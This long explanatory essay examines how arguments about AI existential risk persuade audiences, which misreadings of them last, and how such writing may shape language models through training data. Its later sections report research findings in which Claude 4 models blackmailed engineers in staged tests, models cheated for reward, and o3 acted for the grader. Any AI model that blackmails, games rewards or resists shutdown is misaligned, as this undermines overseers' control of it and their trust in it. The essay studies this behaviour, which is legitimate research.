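People's ratings of how compelling an argument seemed were no better a guide to whether it raised their estimates. The music argument was rated third most compelling but was third worst at raising estimates. One participant gave an argument four out of five and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero. Speakers who judge an argument by how warmly an audience receives it could easily be wrong about whether it changed minds.

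### An evening at Harvard

A public talk in March 2026 produced a larger shift. Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on his book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results.

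About 180 people attended, and the organisers could match surveys from before and after the event for 89 of them. These respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 didn't change them. The change depended strongly on how much people had already heard or read about the arguments.

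| Previous exposure | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers probably changed their views most because the arguments were new to them. The fall among the experts may be due to chance, since it comes from only two people.

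The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title. Before Soares spoke, 93% of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The audience's median estimate of the risk, assuming companies went unimpeded, was around 50%. AI researchers who answered a similar question without that assumption in 2023 gave a median of 5%.

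The study also had no control group. An audience might give higher estimates after an hour of thinking about extinction, whatever the speaker argued, or might feel some pressure to agree with him. Half the audience is missing from the matched results, and nobody surveyed the participants again weeks later. Soares was the speaker and also helped write the study, although he and Kestin describe most of these problems.

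Soares's listeners became more worried even though they heard counterarguments, whereas participants in AI Impacts' first poll became less worried. Kestin, for example, asked Soares whether language models might be easier to align because they learn from human data, much as Barnett had argued. The audiences were very different, but Soares could also answer each objection, while the poll included no replies. A reader of the AI Impacts post suggested adding a response to every counterargument in future polls, which would test whether the replies made a difference.

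### The Munk Debate vote

A more balanced event had a less clear result. On 22 June 2023, at the Munk Debates, a Canadian public debate series, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat. LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion, and 92% said they might change their minds.

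The voting system failed at the end of the Munk debate on AI, so the organisers collected the final votes by email. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, a LessWrong post written soon afterwards, gives an early figure of 61% in favour of the motion. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives the official result, a swing of three points to the sceptics. They won because of that swing, although most voters still disagreed with them.

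A three-point swing doesn't show that the sceptics argued better, because equally persuasive speakers could have produced almost the same swing. The smaller side has more people to win over. If each side won over 10% of the other's supporters, the majority would lose 6.7 points and gain 3.3, so its share would fall from 67% to 63.6%. Nobody knows how many people voted by email, so the change could also be an accident of who replied.

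Readers of the LessWrong post offered other explanations. One wondered whether the 67% were mostly expressing general nervousness about new technology. Another thought that people without strong opinions drift towards 50% when they hear intelligent speakers disagree. A third called the paperclip scenario "incoherent" and thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points. He still moved slightly towards Bengio, mainly because he already knew and agreed with everything the sceptics said. His experience matches the pattern at Harvard, where people who already knew the arguments moved least.

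The debaters discussed whether a very intelligent AI would be benevolent, but none of them named the orthogonality thesis. In the comments, the post's author defended the thesis, and a critic accepted it but thought it proved very little, only that a dangerous AI is possible. The critic compared it to a newspaper article warning that some imaginary machine could destroy humanity, which shouldn't worry readers much unless it also gave them a reason to expect the machine.

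### What opponents disagree about

That criticism may explain why arguments about goals often fail to persuade experts. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and 2026. They used several language models to break each guest's reasoning into premises, including unstated ones, and to sort the premises into facts, forecasts, causal claims, values and definitions.

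Of the conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic and 106 were pessimistic. Almost every possible pair was compared, and in 82% of pairs the two conclusions contradicted each other. The models then searched for the "root" disagreements, those that would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else.

| Type of premise | Share of the speakers' premises | Share of root disagreements |
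|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

In the most common pessimistic story, used by 12 speakers, a superintelligence pursues goals with no place for humans. The most common optimistic answer, given by 10 speakers, was that nobody has a credible way to build one soon. A smaller group argued, as LeCun and Zador had in 2019, that AI wouldn't have harmful drives because people design it.

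LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who considers superintelligence uncontrollable, both treated human extinction as unacceptable. Proving the orthogonality thesis would not settle their main disagreements, which were about whether AI would improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a catastrophic failure.

Similarly, researchers in Gates's interviews who thought advanced AI would never arrive were less likely to accept the argument about goals or the one about shutdown. Someone who wants to persuade them may have to discuss forecasts first.

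Koçak and colleagues mapped disagreements but did not study what changed people's minds, and the reasons guests give on a podcast may not be the ones that convinced them. The sample also reflects one host's choice of guests. The results still fit an earlier project they cite, in which experts with opposing views on AI risk worked together for months and hardly converged.

### Winning a delta on Reddit

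None of these studies observed people changing their minds in ordinary online threads, where most of the debates took place. The best evidence about threads in general comes from r/changemyview, a Reddit community where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Posters award a "delta" to replies that change their view.

*Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) found that a challenger's success was linked to when they joined the discussion and how much they went back and forth with the poster. How the challenger's wording related to the poster's was also highly predictive of success. The paper noted that some posters didn't change their minds even though they had asked to be challenged.

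*Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (2023) examines 3,051 posts from the same community. In threads where someone changed the poster's mind, the first delta came after 58 replies on average. Successful challengers tended to be active participants who replied to others more than others replied to them and who linked separate parts of the discussion. This is a correlation, so replying more might not make anyone more persuasive.

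A delta also doesn't always mean that someone changed their mind. *Change My View?* (2026) distinguishes posters who abandon their view, those who modify it and those who only concede a good point, and all three may award a delta. *ARGUS* (2026), a study of storytelling in persuasive replies, uses a larger collection of threads from 2013 to 2015. Posts in that collection earned an average of 0.57 deltas, but one post can earn several, so the share of posters who changed their minds may be below 57%.

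These studies pool threads on every subject, so they can't show whether arguments about AI goals are more or less persuasive than arguments about other subjects. Their data also comes from well before ChatGPT. r/changemyview also differs from LessWrong because its posters promise to consider changing their position, which Loosemore and Yudkowsky had not done.

If going back and forth does help, it might partly explain why half of Gates's interviewees reported a lasting effect while Field's readers hardly changed their views. An interviewer can find out which premise someone rejects and address it. But Gates asked interviewees whether the conversation had affected them, while Field compared readers' answers before and after. People may report an influence that such a comparison wouldn't detect.

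### Experts, the public and the already worried

Among experts, Russell's argument that an AI may do what you ask instead of what you want has the most support. More than half of those surveyed in 2023 considered the problem very important, and Field's respondents rated his passage above the other three. The argument may appeal to experts because they have seen programs behave this way. But in the one experiment on experts, Russell's passage changed their answers no more clearly than the others did.

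The evidence doesn't support any ranking of how well the arguments persuaded the public. In AI Impacts' polls, whether a page included objections and whether people answered with a slider or buttons seemed to matter at least as much as which argument they read. A campaigner could therefore strongly influence the result of such a poll by choosing its format.

The term "instrumental convergence" seems to have mainly named something many people already believed. In Field's survey, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs, but only 21% knew the term well or fairly well. Many of Gates's researchers likewise accepted the idea behind "AI alignment" without knowing the field. Of the 55 who called the first argument valid, 30 had never heard of it. A name can still help people who share a worry find one another and the relevant research. The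 Harvard audience was already worried too, but the talk also raised the estimates of people who knew little about the subject.

None of these studies tested the paperclip maximiser or wireheading separately. AI Impacts' argument about competent AIs with the wrong goals resembles the paperclip story, and Gates's misleading memo is a mild case of an AI influencing the people who judge it, but neither can show how the famous examples affect an audience. A proper test would give some people the paperclip story, others the same argument without paperclips and a third group something unrelated, then question everyone again months later. It could also compare Bostrom's version of the story with Yudkowsky's, because readers who find it absurd that anyone would ask for a universe of paperclips might take an AI with an accidental goal more seriously.

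## How the arguments spread and which misreadings lasted

Arguments from SL4 and LessWrong reached outsiders when somebody quoted them in a book, shortened them to a phrase, reworked them for a journal or, most recently, included them in the training data for language models. The versions that last aren't always the ones their authors meant.

### From email to print

When Hibbard objected in June 2006 to the way Yudkowsky had criticised him in a draft book chapter, Yudkowsky first explained why he had singled out Hibbard at all. Plenty of AI researchers had made similar mistakes, he wrote, but the book's editors had asked him to quote specific people. In most cases he felt he couldn't. The arguments he opposed existed only in conversation or on email lists, and people don't expect an email they wrote in half an hour to meet the standards of a journal article. So he read the online version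 of Hibbard's book, then searched Hibbard's articles for a passage with the same ideas, because he "specifically wanted a journal citation". (He described the source as a peer-reviewed AI journal, though it was a column in *Computer Graphics*.)

This was considerate towards people who had only sent emails, but it left Hibbard to represent them all. Someone who read only the book could not have known how common the mistake was or who else had made it.

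Space and clarity also affected the choice. Yudkowsky would have liked to use AIXI, Hutter's ideal learner, because its definition is so exact that Hutter could not answer criticism by saying he meant a different algorithm, but explaining it would have taken too many pages. Hibbard wanted him to quote a paragraph from 2004 instead of the one from 2001. Yudkowsky thought the later paragraph had the same problem and was "much less clear to the outside academic reader", but he offered to add a footnote linking to any reply Hibbard wrote. The chapter therefore presented the simple 2001 proposal and a galaxy of smiley faces, while Hibbard's revisions and most of the argument stayed on the mailing lists.

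### From long post to title

Some LessWrong posts about AI risk run to more than 20 pages, according to *From Paperclips to Bombs*, a study of the site. That is too long to repeat in a comment, so people link to the post by its title instead, and several of the best-known titles state a complete claim.

In the 2022 argument over Hibbard, someone recommended Bensinger's "The genie knows, but doesn't care" by name as an answer. Barnett later complained that MIRI's defenders cited it as if it were about an AI that ignores its programmers' goal, when it is about one that follows their faulty code exactly. A link doesn't show whether the person who posted it has read the text, but anyone who knew only the title could easily make this mistake, because the title mentions neither programmers nor code.

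Turner's "Reward is not the optimization target" lost its exceptions in the same way, including the one for language models. Someone who sees only the title will assume it covers every trained AI.

### From forum to scholarship

Academic philosophers came late to the sceptics' side of the debate. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) observed that scholars such as Bostrom had written books and papers about the danger, whereas critics had mostly answered in opinion pieces, interviews, blogs and social media posts. They found hardly any scholarly work that set out the critics' position rigorously, so they reconstructed three of the critics' popular arguments as numbered premises with a conclusion.

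One of the three is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. In their version, the first premise lists four effects of such talk:

- more hype and investment
- technology executives who dominate policy discussions while asking to regulate themselves
- companies that steer public debate towards the future
- politicians who legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet

The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from present harms.

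Separating the premises lets a reader check each one. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. But Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that fear of extinction caused the growth, and thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation. They also noted that extra investment could pay for work on present harms as well as future ones.

This method makes an argument clearer but also separates it from the people who made it. Swoboda and colleagues say they are less concerned with what any particular critic meant, so the critics they cite, such as the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, might not accept the premises as their own. One co-author works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, and critics may think a sceptic would have built a stronger version of the argument.

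Other scholars have drawn on forum posts more directly. Shanahan and Singler (2024) used a prompt that a LessWrong user had posted to start the 43,000-word conversation about consciousness with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, write that their experiment "would not have materialised" without essays by Turner, Carlsmith and the pseudonymous writers nostalgebraist and Janus.

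### Researchers study the forums

Beth Singler, Shanahan's co-author, is an anthropologist at the University of Zurich who studies religion and AI. *Don't read this post* (Singler, 2016) is about LessWrong's most notorious episode. In July 2010 a user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who knew it could exist but didn't help create it. Four hours later Yudkowsky banned the topic, saying that the post had done "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He ended with "KILLTHREAD", a command once used on the SL4 mailing list.

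Outsiders heard about the idea despite the ban. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, Singler traces how the idea draws on older religious arguments and treats the expectation of a superintelligence with its own purposes as "implicit religion", in a field that many people consider secular. She usually combines in-person fieldwork with ethnography of online communities. These methods are well suited to studying how people reacted to an argument and what it reminded them of, but they can't settle whether its premises are true. A resemblance to Pascal's wager is a reason to check an argument for the wager's known flaws, but it doesn't prove that the argument has them.

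Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how the wider AI safety field sustains itself. They describe the field as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They examined four of its activities: forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. To illustrate its influence, they imagine a computer science student who joins a club, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and takes a job building language models. Members like this student work in companies, universities and policy organisations, so they can carry forum arguments into discussions there without anyone mentioning the forums.

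Ahmed and colleagues set out to describe one community in detail, so their work doesn't show whether its habits are unusual. Economists and physicists also recruit students, share assumptions and give prizes. When somebody posted the abstract and introduction on LessWrong, a reader complained that the blocks of text were large and the main point was hard to find. The poster apologised and explained that it wasn't their paper.

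*From Paperclips to Bombs* describes two ways of writing about AI risk, which its researchers found by reading a small sample of posts closely. "Abstract" posts reason philosophically about future superintelligence, while "tangible" posts discuss people misusing existing AI. The researchers wrote 32 typical sentences for each kind, including "Nanobots could disassemble all matter on Earth to create paperclips", and used a program to compare 884 posts with them. The share of posts closer to the tangible sentences rose from 28.5% in the year before ChatGPT's release to 39.5% in the year after.

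The program agreed with human readers on 34 of 40 test posts, which is good but leaves room for error in a shift of 11 percentage points. The rise remained when the researchers kept only the program's most confident classifications. Even after ChatGPT, about three posts in five were closer to the nanobots.

### The charge of insularity

Outsiders often accuse these communities of talking mainly to themselves. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes how researchers who focus on AI's present harms see the "alignment" camp as a cloistered group, mostly highly educated white men from fairly affluent, secular backgrounds. Bristow and colleagues call this a stereotype and don't endorse it, but the results of a 2023 survey of LessWrong users partly match it. Of 558 respondents, 79% were white, 89% were assigned male at birth and more than half worked in computing.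 The respondents were a small, self-selected share of the site's users.

People in the alignment camp reply that their critics often call them alarmist or pseudo-religious without answering their arguments. They add that preventing an AI catastrophe would be worthwhile no matter what else the people worried about it believe.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* includes more practical defences. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, found it much easier to take on people he already knew than to vet strangers. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, said safety researchers outside universities had given him these reasons for not publishing in ordinary venues: everyone they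 wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy.

These replies mostly explain the insularity instead of denying it. Speed is a good reason to post an experiment on a current model without waiting for reviewers, but a poor excuse for not having the older arguments reviewed. Bensinger's 2013 post was ten years old when Barnett challenged how people were using it, so a three-month review would have done little harm. An outside reviewer might have asked Bensinger to specify what the genie doesn't care about.

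Some insiders accept the criticism. An interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked AI safety experts whether their community had made any big mistakes. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, the 17 experts' answers included insularity, relying too much on abstract reasoning, counterproductive messaging and neglecting policy. Several people interviewed for Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* went further and said that Yudkowsky's founding essays for LessWrong provide the raw material for a cult, although the article notes that he has shown little interest in running one.

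### From forum to training data

Language models learn from internet text, which includes people's arguments about what AI will do. In March 2025, Turner warned in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* that a model might learn from such text that AIs are supposed to turn on people, and then behave accordingly. He thought it would be a "dark irony" if people's worries about evil AI helped to create it. A commenter proposed training a small model on "doom-y documents" such as Yudkowsky's writing to see whether it got worse. Turner replied that similar evidence already existed, and that he wanted to know whether the effect would persist if the documents were scattered through ordinary training text.

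He was probably thinking of work like *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, in which Hu, Wright and colleagues trained Anthropic's Claude on documents that discussed its tendency to cheat but contained no examples of cheating. Depending on the documents, the model then cheated either more or less than before. They asked readers to treat the results as preliminary.

In the larger experiment, Tice and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, or word fragments. They varied only the text about AI. One model got ordinary web text. For another, they removed almost everything about AI, from technical articles to stories about HAL 9000. Two more got the ordinary text plus invented news articles, papers and stories, which made up about 1% of the total. AIs behaved badly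 in one model's added text and well in the other's. The researchers then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with a harmful and a harmless option.

| Text about AI in training | Harmful choices, scenarios used to write the invented documents | Harmful choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Almost all removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
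| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, which carried over to scenarios with no matching documents. The bad examples had much less effect, raising the rate of harmful choices from 45% to 51%. A model choosing at random would pick the harmful option half the time, so this rise might only mean that the model had become less sure of the answer. After further training to make all the models helpful and safe, the model with added bad examples even chose harmful options less often than the one with ordinary text. But adding the bad examples late in the first stage of training did have a lasting effect.

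The experiment also can't show how much harm forum posts do. The filter removed over 9% of the training text, including news and fiction, and LessWrong would have been only a small part of that. The models were far weaker than commercial ones, each run was too expensive to repeat, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting as an agent.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a test on a stronger model, similar in size to o4-mini. Researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the good documents that Tice and colleagues had released, another on 230,000 of the bad ones and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason through mathematics and coding problems, with no safety training. On Tice and colleagues' scenarios, the copies still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. In conversations taken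 from real ChatGPT use and in most other chat tests, the good and bad documents led to similar behaviour. On agent tasks, the three copies did equally well on average.

On one test of concern for human wellbeing, the copy trained on text about misbehaving AIs even did better than the copy trained on text about good ones. The researchers had no good explanation, but suggested that training on examples of failure might help a model learn faster from later training what to avoid.

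Anthropic's researchers give stories a larger role. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed engineers in staged tests. They concluded that the models' safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat, and that in tests with tools, the model treated the situation as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned earlier about how AIs behave, "most likely" from science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude. Further training on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude, along with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

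The success of good stories about AI doesn't prove that bad ones caused the problem, because a remedy can work without reversing the cause. Training on conversations in which Claude advised people about their own ethical dilemmas, which weren't stories about AI, also reduced misbehaviour in such tests to about zero.

The explanation for AI models acting "evil" lost its main qualification within days, and Anthropic's own wording seems to have been partly responsible. In their technical post, Kutasov and colleagues mainly blamed gaps in the safety training, and said only that science fiction had probably filled them. *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”*, a report by Ars Technica, quotes the company as attributing the behaviour primarily to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

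AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, has an interest in the question because Tice and colleagues used that scenario as a source for their test questions. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the group accepts that the effect can happen, but says that it usually takes very prominent training text and almost no later training to counteract it, and calls its own writing "a drop in the ocean".

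Rough arithmetic supports them. The whole SL4 archive is 128 megabytes, or about 32 million tokens at four characters each. Tice and colleagues added more than 150 times that much invented text to the main stage of training and saw only a small effect from the bad examples. Companies train on far more text, so SL4's share would be even smaller.

Models don't always act on what they have read. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an attempt to stop cheating on tests from spreading into worse behaviour by using invented documents to teach a model that such cheating is compatible with being a good AI. The model defended this belief even in debate, but the belief didn't protect against worse behaviour as hoped. Telling the model the same thing in its instructions during training worked much better. But Højmark and colleagues found that invented documents about graders strongly affected whether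 OpenAI's o3 kept its promises. Documents about what will earn reward seem to matter more than documents about what AIs are like, though nobody has compared the two directly. What people write about each other may matter too. *Social Priors* (2026) reports that descriptions of AI users shape how far models trust and cooperate, and that text about misaligned AI has a different effect.

Some forum writers have wondered whether they should say less. After Hu and colleagues published their results, *Consider keeping your threat models private* advised against publicising especially novel or catastrophic threats but otherwise supported open discussion. A reader of Turner's post agreed with him but wanted a prominent disclaimer, so that nobody would read it as a case against writing about AI risk. The evidence so far supports the reader's view. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, adding good examples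 worked much better than removing the discussion, and many of those examples had to discuss harmful actions because they described an AI considering one and rejecting it.

### Four misreadings

Nobody has measured why some misreadings of these arguments last, so any explanation has to rest on the texts and on who repeated them.

Many people believe that the paperclip maximiser was told to make paperclips, although in Yudkowsky's version nobody asked for any. The belief persists mainly because a foolish order makes a better story than a training process that goes wrong. Like the legend of King Midas, it has a culprit and a moral. Swoboda and colleagues begin their summary of the case for worry with Midas, and blame an AI's misbehaviour on "our inability to correctly specify what we actually desire". They don't mention that training might fail to instil a well-chosen goal. Bostrom and Yudkowsky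 did more to cause this misreading than anyone else. Bostrom's own book tells the factory version, in which the AI is given the goal of making paperclips, so for his readers it is hardly a misreading. Yudkowsky's first known complaint about the misreading came 15 years after his first known mention of paperclips.

Yudkowsky and Bensinger argued that a superintelligence would understand us perfectly well and pursue a different goal, but another common belief is that AI is dangerous because it will misunderstand us. The sources are ambiguous on this point. In his 2006 reply, Yudkowsky mockingly summed up Hibbard's position as "Oh, so the SI [superintelligence] will know 'That's not what we really mean.'" A reader could easily conclude that he thought it wouldn't know. He then returned to the story of the army's neural network, which had failed to learn what a tank was. Another of his examples,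 an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, has no understanding of anything.

Before about 2020 this confusion had few consequences, because no machine understood people well enough to show the difference between the two claims. Once language models did, readers who had learned the wrong version reasonably thought it had been refuted. Others now read Yudkowsky correctly but disagree with him. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told *El País* in 2024 that she didn't believe a superintelligent system "wouldn't care about our values".

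The belief that a trained AI wants reward confuses a signal that changes a system with something the system values. The everyday meaning of the word encourages this mistake, since people and dogs usually want their rewards. So does the theoretical literature, where agents such as AIXI maximise reward by definition. Russell described his coffee robot in the same terms. The belief may now be partly true of some models, since the late snapshot of o3 often did what it thought the grader would reward. Turner's title has encouraged the opposite mistake, that no AI ever cares about reward.

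Finally, many people wrongly think a machine would need emotions, or at least self-awareness, to resist us. Russell's robot protects its off switch only because it can't fetch coffee if someone switches it off. The misreading persists partly because every creature people have seen fight for its life had feelings, and partly because the correction is harder to picture. *From Paperclips to Bombs* quotes a LessWrong post that calls it "a common misconception" that the danger comes from "something murky" about agents or self-awareness. Its readers then have to imagine drawing a random plan from the space of all writable plans, weighted by length.

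Yudkowsky and Omohundro are less to blame for the misreading that AI would have human emotions or instincts. Yudkowsky's best-known line on the subject is that the AI neither hates nor loves you. Omohundro's word "drives" did suggest instincts, although he defined it differently. Language models have since made the misreading harder to correct, because a model that pleads not to be switched off might be imitating frightened characters from its training text.
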